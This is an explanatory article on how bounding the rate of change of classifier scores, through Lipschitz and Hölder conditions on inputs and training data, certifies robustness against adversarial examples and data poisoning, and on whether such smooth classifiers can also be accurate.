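# Smoothness and continuous dependence on training data as a defence against adversarial examples

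## What are adversarial examples, and what is a smooth classifier?

A classifier is a function that assigns every input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a scanned image with a digit, or an email as "spam" or "legitimate". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. In another attack, called data poisoning, an attacker changes, adds or relabels some training examples to change what the trained classifier does. One proposed defence against both attacks is to learn a classifier whose underlying scores change only at a bounded rate, both as the input changes and as the training data change.

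### Scores, margins and distances

Most classifiers compute a score function, which gives each class a real number, and then pick the class with the highest score. For example, a 28 × 28 grey-scale image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional cube. The score function maps that point to ten scores, one per digit. If "3" has the highest score, 4.1, and "7" has the second highest, 3.6, the label is "3" and the margin, the difference between the top two scores, is 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie, so the margin is zero. With only two classes, a single score is enough. Its sign determines the label and its absolute value is the margin.

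Defining "slightly" requires a measure of distance, and two are common for images. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared brightness changes in all 784 pixels. The l-infinity distance is the largest change in any one pixel. Shifting every pixel by 0.06 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.06 and an l2 distance of 0.06 × √784 = 1.68. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 by both measures. The first change is therefore larger than the second in l2 distance but much smaller in l-infinity distance.

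Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, require that an adversarial example x′ to an input x lie within a stated distance of x and have the same true class, and that the classifier label x correctly but x′ wrongly. The true class is the one a person would assign, even to altered images that never occur in natural data. A "3" redrawn as a "7" is therefore not an adversarial example, and a classifier that changes its label from "3" to "7" is correct.

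### Changed test inputs

According to the historical review *Wild Patterns* (2017), the first systematic attacks on learned classifiers targeted linear spam filters. For a while, many people thought nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. Biggio, Corona and colleagues undermined that idea in 2013 with *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper that went online in 2017. Their attack works on a classifier that outputs a single score. It repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest, while keeping it within a set distance of the original. They first tried it on a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes) trained on 100 digits. The machine misclassified a "3" as a "7", although the altered image hardly resembled a 7. The attack could change the image by at most 5,000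 grey levels in total, or about 6 out of 255 per pixel on average.

Their more realistic test used malware in PDF files. The classifiers counted keywords. An attacker could easily add keywords but could hardly remove any without corrupting the file, so the natural measure of distance was the number of keywords added. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Attackers who could not see the classifier did nearly as well by training their own copy on 100 samples.

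Neural networks looked much safer in the same tests, for a reason that bears on smoothness. Their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, so the attack found no downhill direction and stopped. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the altered file towards typical harmless ones, and the attack got across the flat stretch. A score can be flat at one point and drop steeply a little further on. A defence needs a limit on the slope all the way from the input to the boundary. (On digits, the extra term produced blends of a 3 and a 7, for which it is no longer obvious that "7" is a mistake.)

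In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), working independently, named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest l2 change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found a hard-to-see change for every image and network they tried. One of their MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, fell to zero accuracy under changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square), an l2 distance of about 1.6. Stronger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused it no errors.

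Adversarial examples can also fool networks trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They made adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half, scaled the changes up to 0.1 per pixel, and tested them on a network trained on the second. That network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same strength. The networks of 2013 are now outdated, but the weakness persists. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on smooth networks, describes invisible changes that flip the output of a great many trained models.

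### Continuity and its rates

The scores of an ordinary network are continuous functions of the input, but they have no useful limit on their rate of change. A function is continuous if we can keep the change in its value as small as we like by making the change in input small enough. The function 1000x is continuous, yet changing x by 0.01 changes its value by 10. Szegedy and colleagues called the map from input to output "fairly discontinuous", but this is not literally true of the scores.

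The Lipschitz constant supplies such a limit. It is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. With L = 2, a step of 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.2.

A linear score shows how the Lipschitz constant works and why random noise is a poor test of robustness. Suppose the score multiplies each of the 784 pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.05 and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction, the effects add up and the score moves by 784 × 0.05 × 0.03, or about 1.18. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.04. The attacker's change has length 0.84 in l2 distance, where the Lipschitz constant is 1.4, and length 0.03 in l-infinity distance, where the constant is 39.2. Multiplying the length by the constant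 gives about 1.18 in both cases, but the constant itself depends on the distance used, so the two must be stated together.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the cause of their adversarial examples in the network's Lipschitz constant. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the constant for the whole network. For AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, they computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4 for the eight main layers. Their product is about 790,000, even without the normalization steps between layers. This bound allows an image change of length 0.01 to move the scores by almost 8,000.

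Brau and colleagues treat these large bounds as an explanation of the fragility. Szegedy and colleagues were rightly more careful. A large upper bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, because the true constant may be far smaller, but a small enough bound rules them out. Szegedy and colleagues therefore suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training. The whole proposal on the input side builds on that suggestion.

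The Hölder condition is weaker than the Lipschitz condition. It asks for

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C ‖x − x′‖^α

with an exponent α between 0 and 1. With C = 1 and α = 1/2, a step of 0.01 can move the score by 0.1, ten times what a Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow. The square root of x is the standard example: its slope near zero grows without limit, but it still meets the condition. Many definitions let α equal 1 as well, which brings the Lipschitz condition back as a special case. One of them is in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), where the condition applies only on the region that clean data occupy, so that altered inputs stand out by behaving less regularly. Lipschitz himself, as Brau and colleagues note, first wrote the inequality down in 1864 with the exponent in it.

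Statisticians also use Hölder classes of order above 1, which are defined through derivatives. A class of order 1.5, for example, contains the functions whose first derivative exists, is bounded and meets a Hölder condition with exponent 1/2. The inequality above can't define this class directly, because an exponent of 1.5 would force the function to be constant. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses such classes and allows a different order for each input coordinate. It assumes that the true relation between inputs and labels is smooth, whereas smoothness as a defence is a property that the designer imposes on the learned score, and one does not guarantee the other.

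### Changed training sets

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a year before the 2013 attack on test inputs, that support vector machines are vulnerable to poisoning. They trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to distinguish two digits, then added one more image to the training set. To make it, they took a real image, flipped its label and shifted its pixels in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. In the runs they show, this single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They chose to add data because an attacker can rarely edit an existing database but can often contribute to one, for instance by sending malware to the traps that security firms set to collect it.

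Their method relied on the trained machine changing smoothly when one training image moves, which it does as long as the same training images determine the boundary. This smoothness let them compute the best direction to push the image. The 2013 attack on test inputs likewise follows the slope of the score. Continuity alone therefore gives no protection, and it can even help an attacker find the right direction. For protection, the rate of change has to be small.

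We can treat both threats together by writing the learned score as f(x; S), where x is the input and S is the training set. A learning rule is the procedure that takes S and returns the score function. This notation assumes that S alone determines the result. Network training also uses random starting weights and a random order of examples, so *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) holds both fixed. The score can be continuous in x, in S, or in both. Continuity in x concerns how steeply the score of one trained classifier changes with the input. Continuity in S concerns the stability of the learning rule, which is how far retraining on altered data moves the score at a given input. For example, a rule that ignores the input and always outputs the more common label in S, as a score of +1 or −1, is perfectly flat in x, but if the two labels are almost tied, relabelling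 one or two examples is enough to flip its output for every input.

Continuity in S has no meaning until one states a distance between training sets, and this is less of a formality than it sounds. An attacker can do at least four different things:

- replace some examples with arbitrary others
- flip some labels
- insert new examples
- move every example slightly and leave the labels correct.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) gives the first three a budget of b examples each, and adds removal as a further case. For replacement, the budget is a Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists differ. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead distinguishes bounded changes to the features or labels of up to n examples from replacing those examples with unrelated points.

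In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) study attackers who shift training images slightly without mislabelling any. Checking the labels does not help against these attackers, and if they have altered every image, discarding the altered ones leaves nothing to train on. The distance between the original and altered training sets is the furthest that any one example moves, and it is infinite if any label changes. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) instead adds up how far all the images move.

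These distances can rank the same changes in opposite orders. For a training set of 1,000 images:

| Change | Examples changed | Largest move | Sum of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one image by another at distance 10, same label | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Move every image by 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Flip one label | 1 | infinite | outside its scope |

A learning rule can be very stable by the first measure and still give no protection against the attack in the second row. A claim that a rule is "stable to small changes in the data" therefore needs to specify how change is measured, and a guarantee against poisoning covers only changes that are small by that measure. There is also less work on such guarantees than on those for the input side. Sosnin and colleagues described the training side as "relatively under-explored" as recently as 2025.

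### Why the label must jump

So far smoothness has been a property of a classifier's scores, and its labels cannot be smooth in the same way. If we gradually fade an image that the classifier labels "3" into one that it labels "7", the label has to switch abruptly somewhere along the way, because nothing lies between two labels. Two images on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together and still have different labels. Brau and colleagues conclude that a classifier's label output can be Lipschitz only if it is the same for every input. The term "Lipschitz classifier" therefore refers to a classifier whose scores are Lipschitz.

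Smooth scores also leave points near the boundary exposed. In the two-class case, the score is zero on the boundary, so its size at distance r from the boundary is at most L × r. Inputs close to the boundary therefore have small margins whichever smooth score function the designer chooses, and a small change can always move them across.

Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, make this argument for classification in general, and add that the instability does practical harm only if the exposed region is large. The argument requires the input space to be in one piece. The cube of all possible images is in one piece, but the set of images that occur in practice may not be. If the 3s and the 7s form separate clusters, the boundary can run through the gap between them, where no natural image lies. An image near that boundary is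 still exposed, but nobody is likely to submit one by accident, and an attacker has to make a larger change to a natural image to reach it. The defence depends on whether such a gap exists and is wide compared with the changes an attacker can make.

### The proposal

In its strongest plain form, for two classes and a single score, the proposal is to use a learning rule that satisfies

|f(x; S) − f(x′; S′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ + K d(S, S′)

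for all inputs and all training sets, where d is the stated distance between training sets, and where L and K are small compared with the scores that ordinary inputs receive. The inequality follows from the two separate kinds of continuity by changing one thing at a time, first the input and then the training set. For that step the bound K has to hold at every input, including inputs that an attacker has already altered.

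Suppose an input has score 1, L is 2, and each replaced training example can move the score by at most K = 0.05. An attacker who changes the input by 0.2 and replaces ten training examples can lower the score by at most 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the score stays positive and the label doesn't change. This bound holds however the attacker found the changes. That is its main attraction, because many defences, as Brau and colleagues recount, worked against the known attacks and then failed against stronger or merely better-tuned ones.

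Small values of L and K do not make a classifier robust on their own. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides both constants by 1,000 but leaves every label exactly as easy to flip. Robustness depends on the size of the score relative to the constants, so the learning rule has to keep the scores flat and still push them well away from zero on the inputs that matter. The inequality applies to incorrect labels as well as correct ones, so a classifier that is confidently wrong about an input will also be wrong about everything close to it.

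## How does smoothness guarantee that a label cannot flip?

When the training set is fixed, the score depends only on the input. The margin is how much the score must change before the label flips. If the score's rate of change is bounded, the input must move at least the margin divided by that bound to flip the label. This distance is called a certificate because the label provably stays the same within it.

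### From one score to many

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score f with Lipschitz constant L, and an input x has the positive score s. If an attacker moves x a distance r to x′, the Lipschitz condition guarantees that f(x′) is at least s − L × r, which is positive as long as r is smaller than s/L. With s = 0.6 and L = 2, no change shorter than 0.3 can flip the label. The same bound applies to changes caused by random noise or faulty sensors.

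Once L is known, computing the certificate takes only one evaluation of the score and a division. Finding the exact distance to the decision boundary is much harder. For networks of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), even deciding whether any change of a given size flips the label is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, so no known method solves every case quickly. The certificate, s/L, is only a lower limit on the distance to the boundary, which is further away if the score falls more slowly than L allows.

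With more than two classes, the label flips when some rival's score overtakes the winner's. Suppose each class score separately has Lipschitz constant L. A step of length r can lower the winner by L × r and raise the rival by L × r, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2L × r. The safe radius is

margin / (2L).

The 2 becomes a square root of 2 if L limits the movement of all the scores together. Treat the ten scores of a digit classifier as one point in ten-dimensional space, and suppose that a step of length r moves this point by an l2 distance of at most L × r. If the winner falls by a and the rival rises by b, then a² + b² can be at most (L × r)². The sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, at L × r/√2 each, which makes √2 × L × r in total. The safe radius is now

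margin / (√2 × L),

which is the form that Brau and colleagues give for l2 distances. A margin of 0.5 with L = 1 certifies 0.35 by this formula and 0.25 by the other. The gain disappears if one measures both inputs and scores in l-infinity distance, because a limit on the largest change in any score still lets two scores move by the full amount in opposite directions. The factor is then 2 again.

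The smaller factor also requires a stricter L, one that bounds the change in all the scores jointly rather than in each score separately. For a one-dimensional input x with the two scores x and −x, each score has Lipschitz constant 1 but the pair has constant √2, so both formulas give half the margin. If ten scores all rise at the same rate, their joint constant is √10 times that of each one, although the gaps between them never change. Whether the label can flip depends on the slope of the gap between scores, and both formulas use only an upper bound on that slope.

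### Slopes near the input

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, worked with the slope of the gap directly, and only in the neighbourhood of the input. Let c be the predicted class. Choose a search radius R, and for each rival class j let M_j(R) be the steepest slope of f_c − f_j anywhere within distance R of x. Then the label stays the same for every change no longer than

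min { R, smallest over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / M_j(R) }.

Along a straight line from x to the altered input, the change in the gap is the sum of the slopes along the way. If the line stays within distance R of x, that change is at most the line's length times M_j(R). The formula caps the result at R because the slopes further out are unknown. A larger R raises the cap but covers a larger region, which may include steeper slopes, so one picks the R that gives the largest result.

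"Slope" here means the size of the gradient. That size is the gradient's ordinary length when the attacker's change is measured in the l2 norm, and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries when the change is measured in the l-infinity norm.

A local bound on the slope can certify a much larger distance than a global one. Suppose the gap is 1 and its slope is at most 2 within distance 0.5 of the input but reaches 20 somewhere far away. The global bound certifies a distance of 1/20 = 0.05, while the local bound with R = 0.5 certifies 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this is normal for a good classifier, which would be almost flat over large regions and change sharply between them. The global constant then depends only on the sharp transitions.

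The guarantee should also be calculated separately for each rival class, because the runner-up does not always have the smallest guaranteed distance. Suppose "3" leads "7" by 0.5 and that lead has a maximum slope of 1, while "3" leads "8" by 0.8 with a maximum slope of 4. No change to the input smaller than 0.5 can then make "7" overtake "3", but the guarantee against "8" covers only changes smaller than 0.2.

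For linear classifiers the slope is the same everywhere and the bound is exact. For other classifiers, using the bound requires computing M_j(R) or an upper bound on it. Hein and Andriushchenko did so for networks with one hidden layer, and their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than those from the 2013 method of multiplying layer constants. They warned that the computation their technique requires grows rapidly with more layers. Petersen and Zech describe a local test that needs less computation and doesn't use slopes. It calculates lower and upper limits for every unit in the network, layer by layer, with about as much computation as an ordinary evaluation. If the lower and upper limits on the final score have the same sign, every input in the neighbourhood gets the same label. Work on Lipschitz networks has since mostly returned to global constants, but with layers designed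 to keep the constant at 1.

### When the scores are only Hölder

The same derivation works for the weaker condition. Suppose each class score changes by at most C × r^a when the input moves by r, with a between 0 and 1. The gap then shrinks by at most 2C × r^a. It stays positive as long as r^a is smaller than margin/(2C), so the safe radius is

(margin / 2C)^(1/a).

With a margin of 0.2 and C = 1, the radius is 0.1 for a = 1 and 0.01 for a = 1/2. An example on a line shows that the smaller radius cannot be improved. Let the winner's score be 0.1 − √|x| and the rival's −0.1 + √|x|. Both scores meet the condition with C = 1 and a = 1/2, the margin at x = 0 is 0.2, and the scores tie at x = 0.01.

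The exponent also changes what a larger margin is worth. With C = 1 throughout:

| Margin | Radius, a = 1 | Radius, a = 1/2 | Radius, a = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Doubling the margin doubles the Lipschitz radius but quadruples the Hölder radius for a = 1/2. Above a margin of 2, the Hölder bound certifies the larger radius, because √r is smaller than r once r exceeds 1. That crossing point has little significance because it sits at distance 1, and the units determine what counts as distance 1. If brightness ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same score function would have a different C, and C would change by a different factor for each exponent. In any units, though, a Hölder certificate shrinks much faster than a Lipschitz one as the margin approaches zero.

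### Where Hölder scores come from

Kernel classifiers are the textbook source of this guarantee. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel classifier, such as a support vector machine, scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Every kernel has a feature map Φ, which turns each input into a vector (often with infinitely many entries) so that k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). The score is then the inner product of Φ(x) with a fixed vector w, whose length is the norm of the classifier.

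An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.

A kernel score changes by at most its norm times the distance between the feature vectors. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, treats this as folklore and goes on to the harder question of what it implies for distances between the inputs themselves. The link is the formula

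‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

The safe radius depends on the kernel. Let r be the l2 distance between x and x′, and let γ be a positive width parameter. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−γr²) and the Laplace kernel is exp(−γr). Both equal 1 when the inputs coincide, so the squared feature distance is 2(1 − k), where k is the kernel value. Since 1 − exp(−t) is never more than t, the feature distance is at most √(2γ) × r for the Gaussian kernel and at most √(2γ) × √r for the Laplace kernel. Scores are therefore Lipschitz with the Gaussian kernel and Hölder of order 1/2 with the Laplace kernel. For a two-class problem with a single score of 0.2, a score function of norm 1 and γ = 1, the safe radius is 0.14 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.02 with the Laplace kernel.

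The Gaussian and Laplace kernels give different bounds because their peaks have different shapes. The Gaussian's peak is rounded, so a small step of length r reduces similarity in proportion to r², while the Laplace kernel's pointed peak makes the loss proportional to r. The bound on the change in score depends on the square root of this loss, so it is proportional to r for the Gaussian and √r for the Laplace. Fiedler proves more generally that a kernel with Hölder exponent a gives scores with exponent a/2, so a Lipschitz kernel on its own guarantees only exponent 1/2, which the Gaussian's rounded peak raises to 1.

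Any particular Laplace classifier is Lipschitz, because it is a finite sum of Lipschitz functions, but its Lipschitz constant can be very large even when its norm is small. For example, if two training points 0.0001 apart have large opposite weights and the classifier is scaled to norm 1, then with γ = 1 the score drops by about 0.014 between the points, a slope of about 141. The slope grows without bound as the points get closer, so no single Lipschitz constant covers all Laplace classifiers of norm 1, and a guarantee that uses only the norm has to be a Hölder guarantee. A designer who knows the individual weights can use them to get a Lipschitz guarantee instead.

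The exponent 1/2 also appears in neural network theory. When a network is extremely wide and starts from suitable random weights, training barely changes any individual weight, and the network behaves like a kernel classifier. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, depends on the architecture and not on the data. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) proves that the kernel's feature map is not Lipschitz for two-layer ReLU networks. For inputs of length 1 at distance r, the paper bounds the feature distance by √r + 2r. At r = 0.01, this allows a change of up to 0.12, of which the square root contributes 0.1.

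Bietti and Mairal trace the square root to the training of the first layer. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when the unit switches on, and the feature vector contains these slopes. Rotating the input by a small angle switches a share of the units proportional to that angle. The squared feature distance therefore grows in proportion to the angle, as it does with r for the Laplace kernel. If only the last layer is trained, the feature vector no longer contains the slopes, and the feature map has Lipschitz constant 1. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve also restores the Lipschitz property. For the softplus function, a rounded version of the ReLU, they computed a constant of about 1.75 on inputs of length 1.

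Bietti and Mairal tested two-layer convolutional kernels on slightly deformed images of digits. As the theory predicts, the feature distance from the original image grew faster for the tangent kernel than for the kernel with only the last layer trained. These results don't certify a real network, because a network of finite width lies outside the space of functions that the theorem covers. Its Lipschitz constant may be very large, and they suggest that the mismatch between the network and that space may itself contribute to adversarial examples.

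A Hölder condition can also help detect altered inputs, without certifying anything. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* does this for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. Training penalizes the total squared length of these corrections, so the network learns to separate the classes while moving the data as little as possible. The solution to an idealized version of this problem is an optimal transport map, which carries one distribution onto another with the least movement. Under mild conditions such maps are Hölder, so two nearby clean images receive similar corrections, up to an approximation error. This guarantee weakens away from the clean data, where adversarial examples tend to lie, and a second classifier learns to recognize them by the lengths and directions of their corrections.

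On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the penalty raised the detector's accuracy against AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, from 88.9% to 94.1%. On the TinyImageNet dataset, the penalty made no real difference. An attacker who knew which features the detector used could get about 14% of previously caught examples past it. These results are for attacks from 2023, and a later attack may do better. The constants in the Hölder bound are unknown, so the bound gives no radius for any image.

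### Why continuity alone protects nothing

A finite Lipschitz constant is not enough to prevent adversarial examples, since almost every standard network has one and such networks are still vulnerable. A linear layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The usual activation functions also have small constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists 1 for the ReLU, 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the softmax, correcting earlier papers that gave 1 for the last two. The constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is finite too.

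The main exception is the attention layer, the central component of the transformers used in today's language models. It mixes its inputs with weights that depend on those inputs, so its slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. This makes little difference for images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the slope of a smooth function has a maximum on a closed, bounded region.

The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the size of the Lipschitz constant relative to the margin. Petersen and Zech show that the standard bound on a network's constant grows exponentially with depth. With the bound of about 790,000 for AlexNet, a margin of 10 would certify an l2 distance of roughly 0.000009, which is too small to offer meaningful protection even though the theorem applies.

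Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. The first, an ordinary 56-layer residual network (ResNet-56), labels the image with a margin of 10.2, but that margin vanishes within an l2 distance of about 0.07. The second has Lipschitz constant 1 and certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image. By the formula with √2, its margin must be about 0.34, thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, yet its label holds over more than three times the distance. The true difference in distance may be larger, since the ResNet's label does flip at about 0.07, while 0.24 is only a lower limit for the smooth model. The ResNet's joint constant must be at least 100, because otherwise its margin could not fall from 10.2 to zero within 0.07.

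One image is weak evidence of how often this happens, and neither radius is large. An l2 distance of 0.24, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about one grey level out of 255. But the example shows that a large margin is no evidence of robustness when the constant is large or unknown.

L must also be a true upper bound. Since L is in the denominator, an estimate of half the true value makes every certificate twice as large as it should be. Searching for the steepest slope by trial can only find a value at or below the maximum, so it can underestimate L but never overestimate it. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method, a common way of computing a layer's constant, also approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early gives certificates that are too large.

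### Stable does not mean correct

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. The calculation uses only the scores and L, so a confident mistake also gets a large radius. Petersen and Zech can conclude that no adversarial example exists only because their theorem assumes that the label at the starting point is correct, and in practice the true label is usually unknown.

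Researchers report certified robust accuracy, which counts a test image only if its label is correct and its certified radius is at least a stated size. Using this as a measure of robustness assumes that the true class stays the same throughout the certified radius. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a "3" and certifies a radius of 2, but a few pen strokes at distance 1.5 would turn the image into an "8". The classifier must then label that "8" a "3". A certificate that extends past the true boundary between two classes guarantees a mistake, so the appropriate radius depends on how far apart the classes are.

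## Can a classifier be both smooth and accurate?

If the classes lie some distance apart, there is a score function, simple enough to write in one line, that is perfectly accurate on them and as robust as that distance allows. Trained networks, however, have usually become less accurate when made more robust, and some researchers think this is unavoidable. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) calls the trade-off "inevitable" because overly accurate models tend to be unstable and strongly stable ones may lack expressive power. That is a fair description of many trained networks, but it is not true of functions in general.

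### A score built from distances

Take two classes, A and B, as sets of points, and suppose that every point of A is at least 2r away from every point of B. Define the score of an input x as

g(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / 2,

where the distance to a set is the distance to its nearest point. A positive score means "A" and a negative score means "B".

A step of length t changes the distance from x to any fixed point by at most t, so it also changes the distance to the nearest point of a set by at most t. At worst, the step takes x closer to B by t and further from A by t. The distance to B minus the distance to A then falls by 2t, and g, which is half that difference, falls by t, so g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A point of A is at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from B, so its score is at least r. No change shorter than r can therefore flip its label, and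 the same holds for points of B with the signs reversed.

No classifier can be robust to perturbations larger than r at both points of the closest pair from different classes. If these points are exactly 2r apart, their midpoint is at distance r from each, and its label must differ from that of at least one of them.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality, so it works for l2, l-infinity and any other distance. It also extends to more than two classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) in effect scores each class by minus the input's distance to that class. Each score then has Lipschitz constant 1, and the true class's score is higher than any other by at least 2r, so the formula margin / (2L) again gives a radius of r.

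The construction is related to a 1934 result by Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney, who showed that one can extend a function known only at some points to the whole space without increasing its Lipschitz constant L. In McShane's method, each known point x_i with value y_i gives an upper bound of y_i + L‖x − x_i‖ on the value at x, and the extension takes the lowest of these bounds. (Raising the distance to the power α gives the same result for Hölder functions.) To get a classifier, assign the value r to the points of A and −r to the points of B. These values differ by 2r over a distance of at least 2r, so L = 1 is enough. There are usually many extensions with this constant, and wherever g lies between −r and r, it is halfway between the highest and the lowest of them.

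Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, state the result for a finite dataset. If examples with different labels are always more than c apart, their Proposition 1 gives a score with Lipschitz constant 2/c whose sign stays correct when any training example is moved by less than c/2. The score is a cone of height 1 over each positive example and an upside-down cone over each negative one, and both reach zero at distance c/2. With c = 2r, this guarantees the same radius as g. But the score is zero everywhere outside the cones, so it doesn't classify inputs that are c/2 or more from every training example, whereas g is zero only where the two distances are equal.

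### How far apart are real classes?

At a training example, the size of g is half the distance to the nearest example of the other class. Measuring those distances therefore tells us what radius is possible on a given dataset. Huster and colleagues did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each dataset, 95% of the examples were at least this far from the nearest example of a different class:

| Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
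|---|---|---|
| l2 | 4.06 | 4.58 |
| l-infinity | 0.980 | 0.392 |

A distance-based score would thus guarantee an l2 radius of about 2.0 for 95% of the MNIST examples and about 2.3 for 95% of the CIFAR-10 examples. For comparison, the smooth network that Brau and colleagues tested certified a radius of 0.24 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, express the same idea as a slope. The Lipschitz constant of a dataset is the smallest Lipschitz constant of any function that reproduces all the labels, and they put it at 0.36 for CIFAR-10. If the labels are coded as 0 and 1, this corresponds to a closest pair about 2.8 apart, which fits with the figures above. The steepest slope they found was 13.70 in an undefended network and 1.32 in a network trained with a penalty on steep slopes.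 They measured slopes only at the test images, so the networks' true constants may be larger, and the comparison with 0.36 is fair only if the networks' outputs have the same range as the labels. If they do, the undefended network was at least 38 times steeper than the data required. Designers of Lipschitz networks now fix the constant in advance, so their open question is how large a margin they can get.

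Yang and colleagues looked for the closest pairs. They used an exact search over four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine classes), and measured l-infinity distances:

| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes, training set | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
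| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Test images were slightly further than this from the nearest training image of another class. In every dataset, the radius g can guarantee is larger than the radius researchers usually attack with, although on SVHN it is only 1.5 times as large.

These figures leave out a handful of images. Yang and colleagues dropped three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples because one image appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and another has a plainly wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet they dropped three images that each appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy ones. With the duplicates left in, the smallest distance in both datasets would be zero. Dropping these images is reasonable for finding out what correct labels allow, but the guarantee then covers only the cleaned data.

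The l-infinity distance is also a lenient test of separation, because a large difference in a single pixel is enough to make it large. Two unrelated photographs are therefore nearly always far apart by this measure. Yang and colleagues checked for this effect by assigning labels at random. The real classes were further apart than the random ones, so at least part of the separation comes from the classes themselves.

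### From known points to new ones

The theorem applies to points whose labels are already known. If A and B are the training examples of two classes, g gives a new input the label of its nearest training example, as *Learning Local Metrics and Influential Regions for Classification* (2018) points out. It is therefore exactly as accurate on new inputs as nearest-neighbour classification, and we can infer little about that accuracy from the separation measurements. For example, a new photograph of a cat might be at distance 0.30 from the nearest dog in the training set and 0.35 from the nearest cat. g would label it a dog, even though it is well separated from the training set's dogs. Huster and colleagues expected their own function to generalize poorly.

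If A and B are instead the complete classes, containing every image that could occur, g makes no mistakes, but nobody has those sets. Yang and colleagues prove their theorem in this form and acknowledge that measurements on finite datasets can't show that it applies. They argue that if closer pairs exist, they must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

They also tested whether an ordinary network can represent a function as good as g by including the test images in training. This can't measure how well the network generalises, but it can show what the network is able to represent. Trained normally on CIFAR-10, a large network classified 83.9% of test images correctly, and 41.8% when they attacked it at radius 0.031. With the test images included, the same design and training method reached 100.00% and 99.99%. The figures under attack are not certified, so the guaranteed accuracies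 could be lower. But limited expressive power can't explain the fall from 99.99% to 41.8%. The network could represent a robust classifier, but training on the usual images didn't find one that generalised to new images.

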